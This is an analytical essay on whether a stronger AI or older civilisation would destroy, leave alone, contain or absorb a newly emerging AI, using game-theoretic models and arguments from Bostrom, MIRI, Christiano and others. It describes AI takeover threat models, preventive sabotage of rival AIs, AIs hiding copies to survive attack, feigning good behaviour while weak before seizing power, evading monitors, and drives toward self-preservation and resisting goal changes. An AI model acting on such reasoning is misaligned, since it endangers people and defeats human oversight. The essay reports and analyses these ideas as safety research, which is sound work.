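# Would a Stronger AI or an Older Civilisation Tolerate a Newly Emerging AI?

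## The question and the stronger party's four options

A new AI could emerge when a much stronger party already exists. Another AI on Earth might already run on more hardware and direct more industry than the new one could soon match, or a civilisation around another star might have built its own machines millions of years ago. Whether the stronger party would tolerate the new AI is a problem of strategy between very unequal agents. Discussions of advanced AI often imagine a single very capable AI among humans, with no equal, and most of the written arguments that bear on the problem concern how an AI would treat humans. Anyone who applies those arguments to a second AI has to check whether they still hold.

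The *older party* is the AI or civilisation that already has the advantage in hardware, industry and intelligence. The *newcomer* is a new AI that is gaining power. Either may be a *superintelligence*, an agent that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

### Two settings

On Earth, a stronger AI would probably have a short lead. In historical examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, leading technology projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next (summarised in Katja Grace, *Superintelligence 7*, 2014). Bostrom thinks a gap of that size could matter more in AI, because if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who finds it plausible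 that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Others doubt that any such lead would last.

An older civilisation could have a far longer lead. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so a civilisation that started earlier than ours by just 0.1% of that time would be nearly 14 million years ahead. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligences, or the operators of a simulation in which we live. The observable universe is large enough to hold other civilisations, but Bostrom calls their presence there far from certain and arguably not even likely.

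Distance matters as much as age. Two AIs on one planet draw on the same power stations and chip factories, and the stronger could use even a small lead to act against the weaker within hours of noticing it. A civilisation 1,000 light years away would have an enormous lead, but it would receive the newcomer's first signals after 1,000 years and need at least another 1,000 to reach it. By then the AI would be at least 2,000 years older than when it sent those signals. In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a new AI assumes that even a few days' seniority would make a rival invincible, which is easier to believe on one planet than across a galaxy.

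### What it means to be ahead

Bostrom calls the most important kind of lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning one large enough to let its holder dominate every rival if it chooses. In *Superintelligence*, the lead must be large enough to allow complete world domination. In Grace's account of the chapter, whether a project gains such an advantage is a separate question from whether it uses it, and Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely to use it than a human group would.

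A decisive strategic advantage is harder to achieve than it may look. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it depends on circumstances: a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder has to be safe from existing and future attacks. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) builds this requirement into a stricter definition, under which the holder must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. For states, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise holds that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

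An older party can therefore be well ahead and still have something to lose in a fight. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), calls the weaker position a *major strategic advantage*, meaning enough capability to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI in that position could do terrible damage without being able to win. Sotala also notes that an AI that breaks with its makers may not want to rule anything. It might only want enough room to act on its own and to fend off takeover attempts by stronger AIs. Such a newcomer is dangerous to attack, and the older party may struggle to distinguish it from one that is preparing its own takeover.

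The last term, *singleton*, is also Bostrom's. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agent at the top, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Whether a world order qualifies depends on what else is within its reach. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens lay within reach of Earth, but many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

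Bostrom argues that a singleton could leave room for a second AI. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background conditions so quietly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. But it cannot allow a challenger, and Bostrom expects that an agency with a decisive lead could stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its security depends. A newcomer could live under such an order but could not grow without limit.

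### The four options

The older party can destroy the newcomer. In the discussion under Grace's summary, commenter Sebastian Hagen observes that a dominant AI could deal with a rival project by interfering with its hardware, without attacking the people who run it. He thinks "sabotage" is a better word for this than "war".

The stronger party can leave the newcomer alone, which requires leaving it the resources it runs on as well as not being hostile. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay that reasons from ecology about how an AI would treat humans, counts indifference among the peaceful outcomes and gives the example of people ignoring plankton. But it acknowledges that human indifference has ruined many rainforest species whose habitat people wanted for something else. Similarly, if the stronger party took apart a star for its energy, it would kill a newcomer that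 lived off the starlight, even if it never noticed the newcomer.

Containment means that the older party lets the newcomer exist but watches it and limits what it may control. Hagen also describes such an arrangement, in which a dominant AI monitors other minds, lets them pursue their own business and steps in only if they approach a "predictable ceiling" on their power.

Finally, the older party can absorb the newcomer into its own order through trade, alliance or merger. Bostrom suggests that a new superintelligence that is at least decent and cooperative could be a valuable trading partner for the cosmic host and help uphold its order. The host might not want an antagonistic or quarrelsome one at all. He thinks the newcomer's willingness to cooperate matters more to the host than its particular goals. That willingness depends partly on whether its desire for resources has a limit. He notes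 that humans, for example, would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one per cent chance of a hundred.

### Fear and resources

An older party might destroy a newcomer because it fears what the newcomer will become, or because it wants the resources the newcomer uses.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, separates the argument from resources and the argument from fear in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where the possible victim is humanity. He argues that an AI would not ignore the Earth just because the sun and the asteroids hold much more energy. It can harvest both the sun and the biosphere, and the biosphere is worth taking as long as it yields more energy than collecting it uses. His argument from fear is that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real problem for the first.

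If the potential rival already exists, the fear is more direct. States offer a rough parallel. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some leaders who face the prospect of a rival gaining a monopoly on power through AI may turn to preventive action, striking now because the target will be stronger later.

Fear of the newcomer and desire for its resources call for different remedies. A newcomer that could prove it would never grow past a certain size would remove the fear but not the desire for its resources. One that lived on almost nothing would have little worth taking, but might still frighten a neighbour who expected it to grow. Fear also pushes the older party to strike early, before the newcomer can defend itself, while a party that only wants the newcomer's energy supply can wait until it is convenient to take it.

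### What each option costs

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that greater capability makes a competitor easier to eliminate but also easier to avoid, so we can't tell from capability alone which an AI would choose. The choice depends on how the effort and resources each option would take compare.

If the older party leaves the newcomer alone, it gives up the resources the newcomer takes (R) and faces a chance (q) that the newcomer later overtakes it, causing it a loss (L). In return, it gets any benefits of the newcomer's existence (B), such as trade, knowledge or satisfaction that the newcomer exists. If it destroys the newcomer, it spends resources on the operation (S) and faces any retaliation by the newcomer or punishment by others (P). If it contains the newcomer, it gives up a small allowance of resources (R'), spends resources on monitoring (M), and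 still faces some risk of being overtaken (q' times L).

Suppose the older party holds 1,000,000 units of resources. The newcomer would take 100 of them, and the older party would lose 500,000 if it were overtaken. The older party could use 5 units to destroy the newcomer. Or it could contain the newcomer by giving it an allowance of 1 unit and using 2 to monitor it, which would leave a one-in-a-million chance of being overtaken. These numbers are made up for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter.

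| Option | Cost | In the example, with q, B and P at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | R + qL − B | 100 |
| Destroy | S + P | 5 |
| Contain | R' + M + q'L | 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 |

The table has no row for absorption because what the older party gives up depends on the bargain. The same terms still apply, with R as what the older party concedes, B as what the newcomer contributes, and q as the chance that the newcomer breaks the deal and wins.

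In the table q is zero, which means the newcomer will never threaten anybody. Leaving it alone still costs 100 units, while destroying it costs 5, so destruction is cheaper unless B and P together exceed 95. Being harmless therefore does not guarantee the newcomer's safety. Only a ten-thousandth of the older party's holdings is at stake, but a party that simply minimises cost will choose the cheaper option even when it could easily bear the more expensive one.

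This result holds only if R is larger than S, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gives a reason to doubt that it always would be. Replying to Soares, he guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. In the example, that is at most a thousandth of one unit, far less than the 5 units that destruction requires. He argues that even a faint preference for or against the weaker party's survival would outweigh such a small gain, so B would decide the outcome. His estimate fits a species that stays on one planet much better than an AI that builds power plants and launches probes, because R grows as the newcomer does. Christiano also allows that the calculation changes when AI systems of similar strength are fighting each other, because a few days' head start could then win one side a much larger share of all resources. An older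 party with a serious rival elsewhere may therefore want resources that it would otherwise let the newcomer keep.

The older party's fear depends on q. If q is only one in 5,000, the expected loss from being overtaken already equals the 100 units of resources the newcomer consumes. At one in a hundred, the expected loss is 5,000 units, fifty times as much. When the older party has this much to lose, fear will usually be the stronger motive, unless the newcomer has no prospect of catching up.

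Containment comes out best in the example, but only narrowly. If destruction brings no punishment, containment loses its advantage once the remaining risk exceeds four in a million, or if monitoring takes 4 units instead of the assumed 2. Soares thinks taking humanity apart sounds much easier than building monitoring that could reliably catch people who were trying both to create a competing superintelligence and to evade the monitors. A very intelligent newcomer should be even harder to monitor. Christiano, by contrast, thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

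Where containment leaves the older party better off than destruction, both sides should prefer it, since the older party saves 1.5 units and the newcomer survives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as any outcome, between parties whose interests partly overlap, that could be improved for one of them without making another worse off. Destroying the newcomer would be a conflict in this sense if containing it would have left the older party better off. The paper lists the inability to commit credibly to a peaceful agreement as one of the major causes of such conflict. That problem arises here because the newcomer has to promise now that it will keep to its ceiling later, when it may be strong enough to break through it.

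## The case for destroying a newcomer early

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. Part of their case is the argument from fear already described, that people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. According to *The Problem*, a shorter statement of MIRI's position, a superintelligence that could easily get rid of all its rivals for good would probably do so.

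A newcomer could become a serious rival just by getting more hardware, but destroying it would leave its makers free to try again. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He says OpenAI would call that a failure and build another AI. An older AI on Earth would therefore have to keep destroying newcomers or control the chip factories and data centres that make them possible. Either would take much more effort than a single act of sabotage.

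MIRI's prediction also depends on the word "easy". It covers cases where an AI could remove a rival with very little risk and few resources, and leaves open how much of either the AI would accept.

Under the question *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, the book's online supplement warns against giving absolute power to a mind that might kill its neighbours or stop any from coming into existence. It includes a parable by Soares in which an AI spreads out from Earth at nearly the speed of light and tears stars apart for their energy, including stars that young alien civilisations orbit. The AI would take these stars whether or not the aliens could ever become dangerous. The case for striking early also needs a reason to think that waiting is dangerous.

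### Drives that most goals would produce

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gives an early account of why an AI might come into conflict with others whatever its goals were. Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers counteract them. An AI whose only goal is to win at chess will win no more games once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to protect itself. More computing power and a better design would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire resources and improve itself. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because a version with different goals might stop playing chess. MIRI likewise argues that a capable AI that pursues goals has a reason to protect itself even without a survival instinct like ours.

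If Omohundro is right, an older party can predict much of a newcomer's behaviour without knowing its goals. The newcomer will probably try to get more hardware and energy, make itself more capable and avoid being shut down. Each of these makes it a stronger competitor. The older party has the same drives, so it will want the same hardware and energy, and protection from anyone who could take them.

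This shows that the two parties' interests conflict, but not that the older party will attack. Self-protection is also a reason to avoid a fight that might go wrong, and an efficient AI would rather not waste resources on one. Whether the older party attacks depends on its alternatives, especially whether the two could reach an agreement.

### Why the two might fail to agree

Most conflicts of interest do not end in war. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), showed that under very broad conditions both sides would prefer some settlement to a costly and risky fight. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. Suppose two sides each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute. Each can expect 40% of the original resources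 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. If their chances of winning were 30% and 70%, they could expect 24% and 56%. The weaker side would have to accept a smaller share, but the two sides could still divide the 20% that war would have destroyed.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational parties might fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

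The second problem is the more serious one for a growing newcomer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum essay, applies Fearon's model to states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that a settlement should divide the stakes roughly in proportion to each side's military strength. A newcomer with a 0.1% chance of winning might settle for almost nothing today. If its chance later rises to 40%, it will want a much larger share, and the older party can foresee this.

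Powell (2006) found that the same basic mechanism can lead to several kinds of conflict that people often treat separately: preventive war, pre-emptive attack when striking first gives an advantage, and conflict over anything that affects future bargaining power. The newcomer's requests are likely to involve things that affect its bargaining power. If it asks for more chips, or for permission to improve itself, the older party can't grant even part of the request without making the newcomer stronger. Goldstein points out that even a compromise allowing limited self-improvement would shift power to a limited extent.

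States have acted on such fears. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He also says some scholars think the First World War began because Germany wanted to prevent Russia from growing relatively stronger. These cases support the claim that rational leaders can fear a rival's growth enough to attack, but they are weaker evidence that the stronger party would destroy its rival altogether. Israel destroyed a reactor without trying to destroy Iraq, and an older AI might similarly destroy a newcomer's data centres without trying to erase every copy of it.

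### When an attack pays

A simplified version of Fearon and Powell's reasoning shows how large the shift in power must be. Suppose the two parties are dividing an endless stream of resources worth 1 today. The discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the older party values the next period compared with this one. This period's resources are worth 1 − δ, and all later resources together are worth δ.

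The newcomer would win a fight now with probability p₁, or a fight in any later period with probability p₂. The winner takes everything. Whoever wins, the older party loses c_O from fighting and the newcomer loses c_N, both as shares of the total.

If the older party attacks now, it can expect:

1 − p₁ − c_O

If it waits, the best it can hope for is to keep all of this period's resources, worth 1 − δ. From the next period on, the newcomer could expect p₂ − c_N from a fight, so it will not accept less than that. At most 1 − p₂ + c_N is left for the older party, and it values that at δ(1 − p₂ + c_N) today. Adding the two parts gives:

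1 − δp₂ + δc_N

Attacking is better when the first expression is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_O + δc_N

The older party attacks when the growth in the newcomer's chances, adjusted for the delay, is greater than the costs that the two sides would save by staying at peace.

In the three cases below, δ is 0.99, p₁ is 0.001 and c_N is 0.005. As before, the numbers are only illustrations.

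| Case | Older party's payoff from attacking | Its best payoff from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₂ = 0.01, c_O = 0.005 | 0.99400 | 0.99505 | Wait |
| p₂ = 0.4, c_O = 0.005 | 0.99400 | 0.60895 | Attack |
| p₂ = 0.01, c_O = 0.0001 | 0.99890 | 0.99505 | Attack |

In the first case, the newcomer's chance of winning will rise tenfold, but only to 1%. The older party expects to lose more by attacking than by leaving the newcomer alone, so it waits.

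In the second case, the newcomer will eventually have a 40% chance of winning a war, and the older party could lose more than a third of the resources by waiting. Yet both sides would do better with a permanent deal that gave the newcomer 0.3% of the resources than with an immediate war. The older party would keep 99.7%, compared with the 99.4% it can expect from attacking, and the newcomer would survive rather than almost certainly lose. But once the newcomer has a 40% chance of winning, it could expect 39.5% from a fight, so it would have no reason to keep accepting 0.3% unless something held it to the deal.

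The third case has the same small threat as the first, but the answer changes solely because the attacker gives up only a fiftieth as much by attacking.

The decision also depends on how much the older party discounts the future. Suppose it values each year 1% less than the year before, and the newcomer will need 500 years to reach its 40% chance. Discounting then shrinks that danger by a factor of about 150, and with c_O at 0.005 the older party should leave the newcomer alone for now. An AI that cared as much about the distant future as about the present would give a threat 500 years away almost its full weight, so it would lack this reason to wait.

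### What a very large lead changes

A larger lead makes the newcomer less dangerous, which is a reason to spare it, but it also reduces the losses from destroying it. The second effect can outweigh the first. In the table, a threat of 1% was tolerable when an attack meant losing 0.5% of everything, but not when it meant losing 0.01%.

Goldstein excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans from his analysis for a related reason. He says strategic models of conflict don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power grows. In Fearon's model, those costs make peace attractive to both sides. Without them, the stronger party has little to gain from a settlement.

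This argument does not apply to every newcomer. Suppose the older party would lose nothing by attacking and the newcomer has no chance of winning now. The condition then reduces to p₂ > c_N, which means that the newcomer must one day be able to gain more from a fight than it would lose by fighting. If it never reaches that point, it can't use the threat of war to demand anything, so the older party can keep everything without attacking and would gain nothing from a strike. Goldstein reports a similar finding about states from the political scientist Jack Levy, that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the challenger has limited room to grow.

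But p₂ only has to be large compared with the losses from fighting. If the newcomer had a one-in-a-million chance of eventually winning, and each side would lose one part in a hundred million in a fight, attacking would still be the better choice in the model. An older party therefore can't conclude that it should spare a newcomer just because the newcomer will probably never catch up. It has to compare that chance with the losses from a fight, and its estimates of such small numbers will be very uncertain.

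The faster the newcomer grows, the less time the older party can safely spend studying it. Goldstein quotes Levy's explanation that a rapid shift in power gives the declining side less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. Fearon argues in later work that when power shifts gradually, rational parties may still be able to avoid war by bargaining.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an abrupt change in AI, which they compare to a nuclear chain reaction in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, a supplement page about the fictional AI in their book. A reaction that produces 0.98 neutrons for each neutron it uses dies out, while one that produces 1.02 explodes. If newcomers develop this way, their apparent weakness today gives the older party little reassurance. Kraus (2025), in a review of the book titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three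 Unsettled Questions*, replies that such a sharp break is far from certain.

### Hidden intentions

The argument so far depends on the older party knowing how dangerous the newcomer will become. In practice the older party would have to guess, and the newcomer has good reason to mislead it.

MIRI describes how an AI could behave well while it is weak and seize power once it has the chance. MIRI argues that this strategy is so obvious that even people of modest intelligence can manage it. A peaceful newcomer would also behave well, so if hostile newcomers used this strategy, the older party could not tell the two apart by their behaviour while they were weak.

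MIRI's argument is about humans trying to test a mind far more intelligent than they are. An older superintelligence on the same planet might obtain the newcomer's code and training data, run copies of it in simulations and understand the results better than any human could. The argument from hidden intentions is therefore weaker in that case than when the two are in different star systems, where the older party may have only faint signals to go on.

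*AI Rights for Human Safety* reaches a bleaker result for humans and misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with ours. In its formal models, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. If an older party and a newcomer were in that situation, each would do better by attacking even if it were certain that the other would be peaceful.

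A Hobbesian trap requires much less hostility than this. Both sides would prefer peace if they could be sure of each other, but each attacks because it fears that the other will. Goldstein uses a game with this structure to analyse how wars escalate. In the game, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 0.3 and its victim gets nothing.

A side that expects the other to hold back should do the same, since holding back is then worth 0.4 and attacking only 0.3. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is more than one half. But if being the victim means extinction, and a side values this at −10 instead of zero, it should attack whenever it thinks that chance is more than about 1%. It is no more aggressive than before and still likes peace best, but it has much more to lose if it wrongly expects the other side to hold back.

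### The dark forest

The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin applies this kind of reasoning to the whole universe in *The Dark Forest* (2008). One of his characters assumes that survival is the first need of every civilisation, and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. A civilisation that discovers another can't tell whether it is friendly. Even if both are friendly, neither can be sure that the other trusts it, or that the other believes it is trusted. Liu calls this a chain of suspicion. The stronger civilisation also can't count on staying stronger, because technology may advance explosively in much less time than it takes to cross space. In the novel, the safest policy is therefore to stay hidden and destroy any civilisation that reveals its position.

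The philosophers Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis make a scholarly version of the case in *A Game of Stars* (2018), which discusses whether humans should message extraterrestrials. They connect the Hobbesian trap to the problem of radical translation, which is how to interpret a language when you share no background with its speakers. Two parties that can't reliably understand each other will struggle to give each other the reassurance they need to escape the trap.

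A newcomer AI fits Liu's assumptions better than a young biological civilisation does. It could grow much faster, and it might have no body, history or culture that would help others guess at its goals.

Distance makes the problem worse, because the older party's information is out of date. In the earlier example of a civilisation 1,000 light years away, even an immediate strike at the speed of light would arrive 2,000 years after the newcomer's first signals. If the older party first asked a question and waited for the answer, the strike would arrive 4,000 years after those signals.

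If an attacker is 1,000 light years away and its weapon travels at light speed, striking without asking helps only if the newcomer becomes able to survive an attack between 2,000 and 4,000 years after its first signals. If that happens sooner, even an immediate strike comes too late, and the attacker has attacked something that can now fight back. If it happens later, the attacker had time to ask first. A slower weapon would delay this window without lengthening it. Someone who accepts Liu's argument could reply that asking is pointless because the answer might be a lie, but even an immediate strike would arrive too late to stop an AI that can become dangerous within a century, which is the kind most worth destroying.

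On one planet this difficulty almost disappears. The older AI has a better chance of success if it strikes early, but it also has less reason to strike before investigating.

### What a strike could cost the attacker

An older party that strikes a newcomer may reveal its location, and how it treats its neighbours, to any third party that is watching. Liu's novel shows how the weaker side can use the threat of exposure. Humanity holds off a far stronger civilisation by threatening to broadcast the location of the enemy's home star, which would invite others to destroy it.

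On Earth, the third parties would be humans and other AIs. Kraus argues that a superintelligence might struggle to defeat the many other intelligent beings who want to stop any single agent from taking over. There are billions of humans, and there could by then be billions of highly competent AI agents. By Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on their side, so the AIs could work together and exclude humanity. That should worry an older AI as well as humans, because AIs that can coordinate that well could also coordinate against one that has started destroying its peers.

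The strike may also miss some copies of the newcomer. A newcomer that expected an attack could hide copies of itself in many data centres or, later, send them to other planets. An attacker that can't be sure of finding them all has a reason to wait until it can, even though the newcomer's growth makes waiting riskier.

The model gives a rough idea of how much these risks matter. In the third case in the table, where the threat was small and the attack took few resources, attacking was better than waiting by only 0.00385. That advantage would disappear if a surviving copy had about a one-in-200 chance of eventually winning, or if the older party expected third parties to impose losses of 0.4% of everything at stake. In the second case, where the newcomer would eventually have a 40% chance of winning, attacking was better by 0.385, and the older party should still attack if its chance of success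 were only two in three. Fear of failure and punishment can therefore protect a newcomer that poses a small threat, but it gives much less protection to one that the older party expects to become its equal.

Janne Korhonen's *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) uses the history of nuclear deterrence to examine retaliation between civilisations. The title refers to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would attack because both would be destroyed. Korhonen argues that a civilisation is unlikely to attack another merely because it might one day become a threat. The attacker would find it very difficult to be sure of success, and a failed attack would turn a possible enemy into a real one. A message from an apparently weak newcomer could also be bait, set by someone stronger to draw out aggressors. Even so, Korhonen thinks the ability to travel between stars might itself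 look threatening, and he advises caution about interstellar missions.

The Cold War comparison is weaker when one side is very new. The United States and the Soviet Union could each see that the other had weapons that would survive a first strike. A newcomer has none, so it can deter an attack only if the older party is unsure whether it has hidden copies or unseen allies, or has set a trap. That uncertainty is lowest when the newcomer is youngest and confined to a few known buildings, which is also when it is easiest to attack.

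Finally, a strike may destroy something the older party could have used, and how much it destroys depends on the method. An AI that took over a newcomer's data centre would keep the chips and could run more copies of itself on them, losing only whatever was unusual about the newcomer's knowledge or way of thinking. MIRI doubts that a superintelligence would find much use for weaker partners, and gives the example of horses, which people stopped keeping for work once they had cars. Across interstellar distances, an attacker that destroys a newcomer from afar gains safety but no resources until it travels there to collect them. This makes the attack less attractive than in the model, where the winner takes everything at once.

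## The case for leaving a newcomer alone

An older party with an overwhelming lead might leave a newcomer alone because it would lose little by doing so. A civilisation that runs on the light of a thousand stars would barely miss the power that a few data centres use. It might also gain something from the newcomer's existence, such as knowledge, variety or a future trading partner. Or it might care slightly about other agents, enough to accept a small loss for their sake.

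Most of the debate about these possibilities concerns humans and the sunlight that reaches Earth. The case for leaving humans alone is easier to make than the case for leaving a newcomer AI alone, because the newcomer could itself become a rival to a superintelligence, while humans would have to build one.

### The dispute over a little sunlight

Some people who expect superintelligence to be safe say that the solar system is so large that an AI would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 MIRI essay. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would lose it about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy income. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he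 is rich.

Yudkowsky's argument allows for Arnault giving money away. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth alone gives him no reason to want any particular thing. He would also run out of money after about 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. Similarly, however much energy an older party already had, it would do slightly better by taking a newcomer's energy if it had no interest in the newcomer.

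Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong, objected to the comparison with Arnault. One estimated that he had given around $100 million to charity, about 0.1% of his wealth, so it would have been right to expect him to spare a little for the less fortunate. Another replied that he gives to causes he chooses, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that nothing makes humanity an obvious choice for an AI. If a superintelligence gave humans a planet, every earlier generation of AI might want one too.

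The number of possible claimants matters even more when they are AIs. In the earlier example, the older party holds 1,000,000 units of resources and the newcomer takes 100. If the older party left every such newcomer alone, 10,000 of them would take everything it had. On Earth, where software is easy to copy, that many could appear quickly.

One reader suggested a more sympathetic comparison, in which you own a company that makes $77 a year, and Arnault takes it over and expands it until it makes $170 billion a year. You might reasonably ask to keep $77 a year as a pension. Similarly, humans would be asking to keep sunlight they already have. A newcomer around a distant star could make the same request, since the older party has never used it, but a newcomer on Earth would more often be asking for chips and electricity that the older AI already uses or wants.

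A newcomer's share may not stay small either. If it began with as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun and doubled its use every year, it would need the Sun's entire output after 31 years. Further growth would be slower, because even light takes years to reach the next star. So the argument that a newcomer's share is small works better for a galactic civilisation than for an AI in the same solar system as the newcomer.

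### Diminishing returns

A party has diminishing returns if it values each further unit of resources less than the one before. This may not favour tolerance, because a very rich party would hardly notice either the 100 units it would lose by leaving the newcomer alone or the 5 units it would use to destroy it.

Suppose the older party values its holdings by their natural logarithm, a standard way to represent diminishing returns. If it starts with 1,000,000 units, losing 100 by leaving the newcomer alone lowers this value by 0.0001, and losing 5 by destroying the newcomer lowers it by 0.000005. The first loss is still twenty times the second. Any other smooth curve would give almost the same ratio, because both losses are tiny compared with the whole. A party that wanted only 10,000 units and had no use for more would lose nothing it valued either way, so it would have no reason to prefer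 either option.

Diminishing returns help the newcomer only if the older party has some other reason to spare it. Suppose the older party holds W units and gives the newcomer's survival a value of v, on the same logarithmic scale. If the newcomer poses no threat, sparing it is better when:

v > ln(W − 5) − ln(W − 100) ≈ 95/W

If the older party has 1,000,000 units, v must be more than 0.000095 for it to leave the newcomer alone. With a billion units, a thousandth of that is enough. The richer the older party is, the less concern it needs to spare the newcomer, but if v is zero it does better by destroying the newcomer, however rich it is.

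Diminishing returns also make the older party more afraid of losing what it has. If it values every unit equally and stands to lose half its holdings, a one-in-5,000 chance of being overtaken is as bad as losing 100 units for certain. On the logarithmic scale, a one-in-6,900 chance is as bad as that certain loss, and if being overtaken would leave it with a single unit, so is a chance of about one in 138,000. So a party with diminishing returns may be generous to a harmless newcomer but less willing than others to tolerate a dangerous one.

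Yudkowsky also doubts that a superintelligence would stay content with a limited amount of energy. An AI with a hundred goals would want all of the Sun's energy if having more always helped it achieve even one of them slightly better. An AI that wanted only a good enough result might still build a helper without that restraint, because the helper would also achieve the result. For example, an older AI or civilisation with modest aims might hand its defence to a system that treated every newcomer as a threat.

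In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions the more general assumption that most goals lead agents to seek power. He argues that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes it strongly enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. If he is right, there is less reason to expect that an older party would want a newcomer's resources, or that the newcomer would keep growing. But even if the older party has found no good argument that newcomers seek power, it still doesn't know that a particular newcomer won't.

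### Slight concern for weaker agents

Christiano's point that a faint preference for saving humans could be enough to save them matters only if an AI would have that preference. In his exchanges with Soares, he argues that an AI may well care a tiny amount about whatever weak agents exist. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting the environment and on many other goals.

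Christiano argues that training or evolution puts almost no pressure on a mind to lose such a small degree of kindness. He adds that if a mind's preferences are a messy collection of many parts, there are many chances for one of those parts to favour the survival of other agents. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can examine, and he thinks they would devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents.

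Soares doubts that humans are kind in quite this way. He guesses that if we met a young alien species, we would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than fulfil the wishes it already had. He expects that most ways of caring about weaker agents would not leave those agents alive and recognisable. During the exchange he moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep humans and warp them instead of killing them. The same could happen to a newcomer, whose code would be much easier to rewrite than a human brain.

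A slightly kind AI might also wonder why it should favour agents that already exist over better ones it could create. This is a particular problem for a newcomer AI, because its chips could run another mind that the older party liked more.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He puts the chance that this motive would not be enough, for reasons such as extreme impatience or an industrial race between AIs, at about 20%. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that an AI would have a small motive and that it would be enough. A reader who found the reasoning sensible still gave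 no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little, and both people's estimates are guesses about AIs that nobody has built yet.

Greenblatt thinks slight concern could stop an AI from killing people as a side effect of building its industry, but probably wouldn't stop it from killing them to gain or keep power. A newcomer that may become a competitor threatens the older party's power, so this exception is much more likely to apply to it than to humans.

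In the earlier example, even a harmless newcomer has to be worth more than 95 units to the older party, or 95 millionths of its holdings, so concern worth only one millionth would be far too weak. The table also includes the possibility that the newcomer overtakes the older party, which would then lose 500,000 units. In the table, every unit has equal value and nobody punishes the older party for destroying the newcomer.

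| Most the older party would give up for the newcomer's existence | In units | Chance of being overtaken above which destruction is better |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth of its holdings | 1 | Destruction is better even at zero |
| One ten-thousandth | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One thousandth | 1,000 | About 1 in 550 |
| One hundredth | 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |

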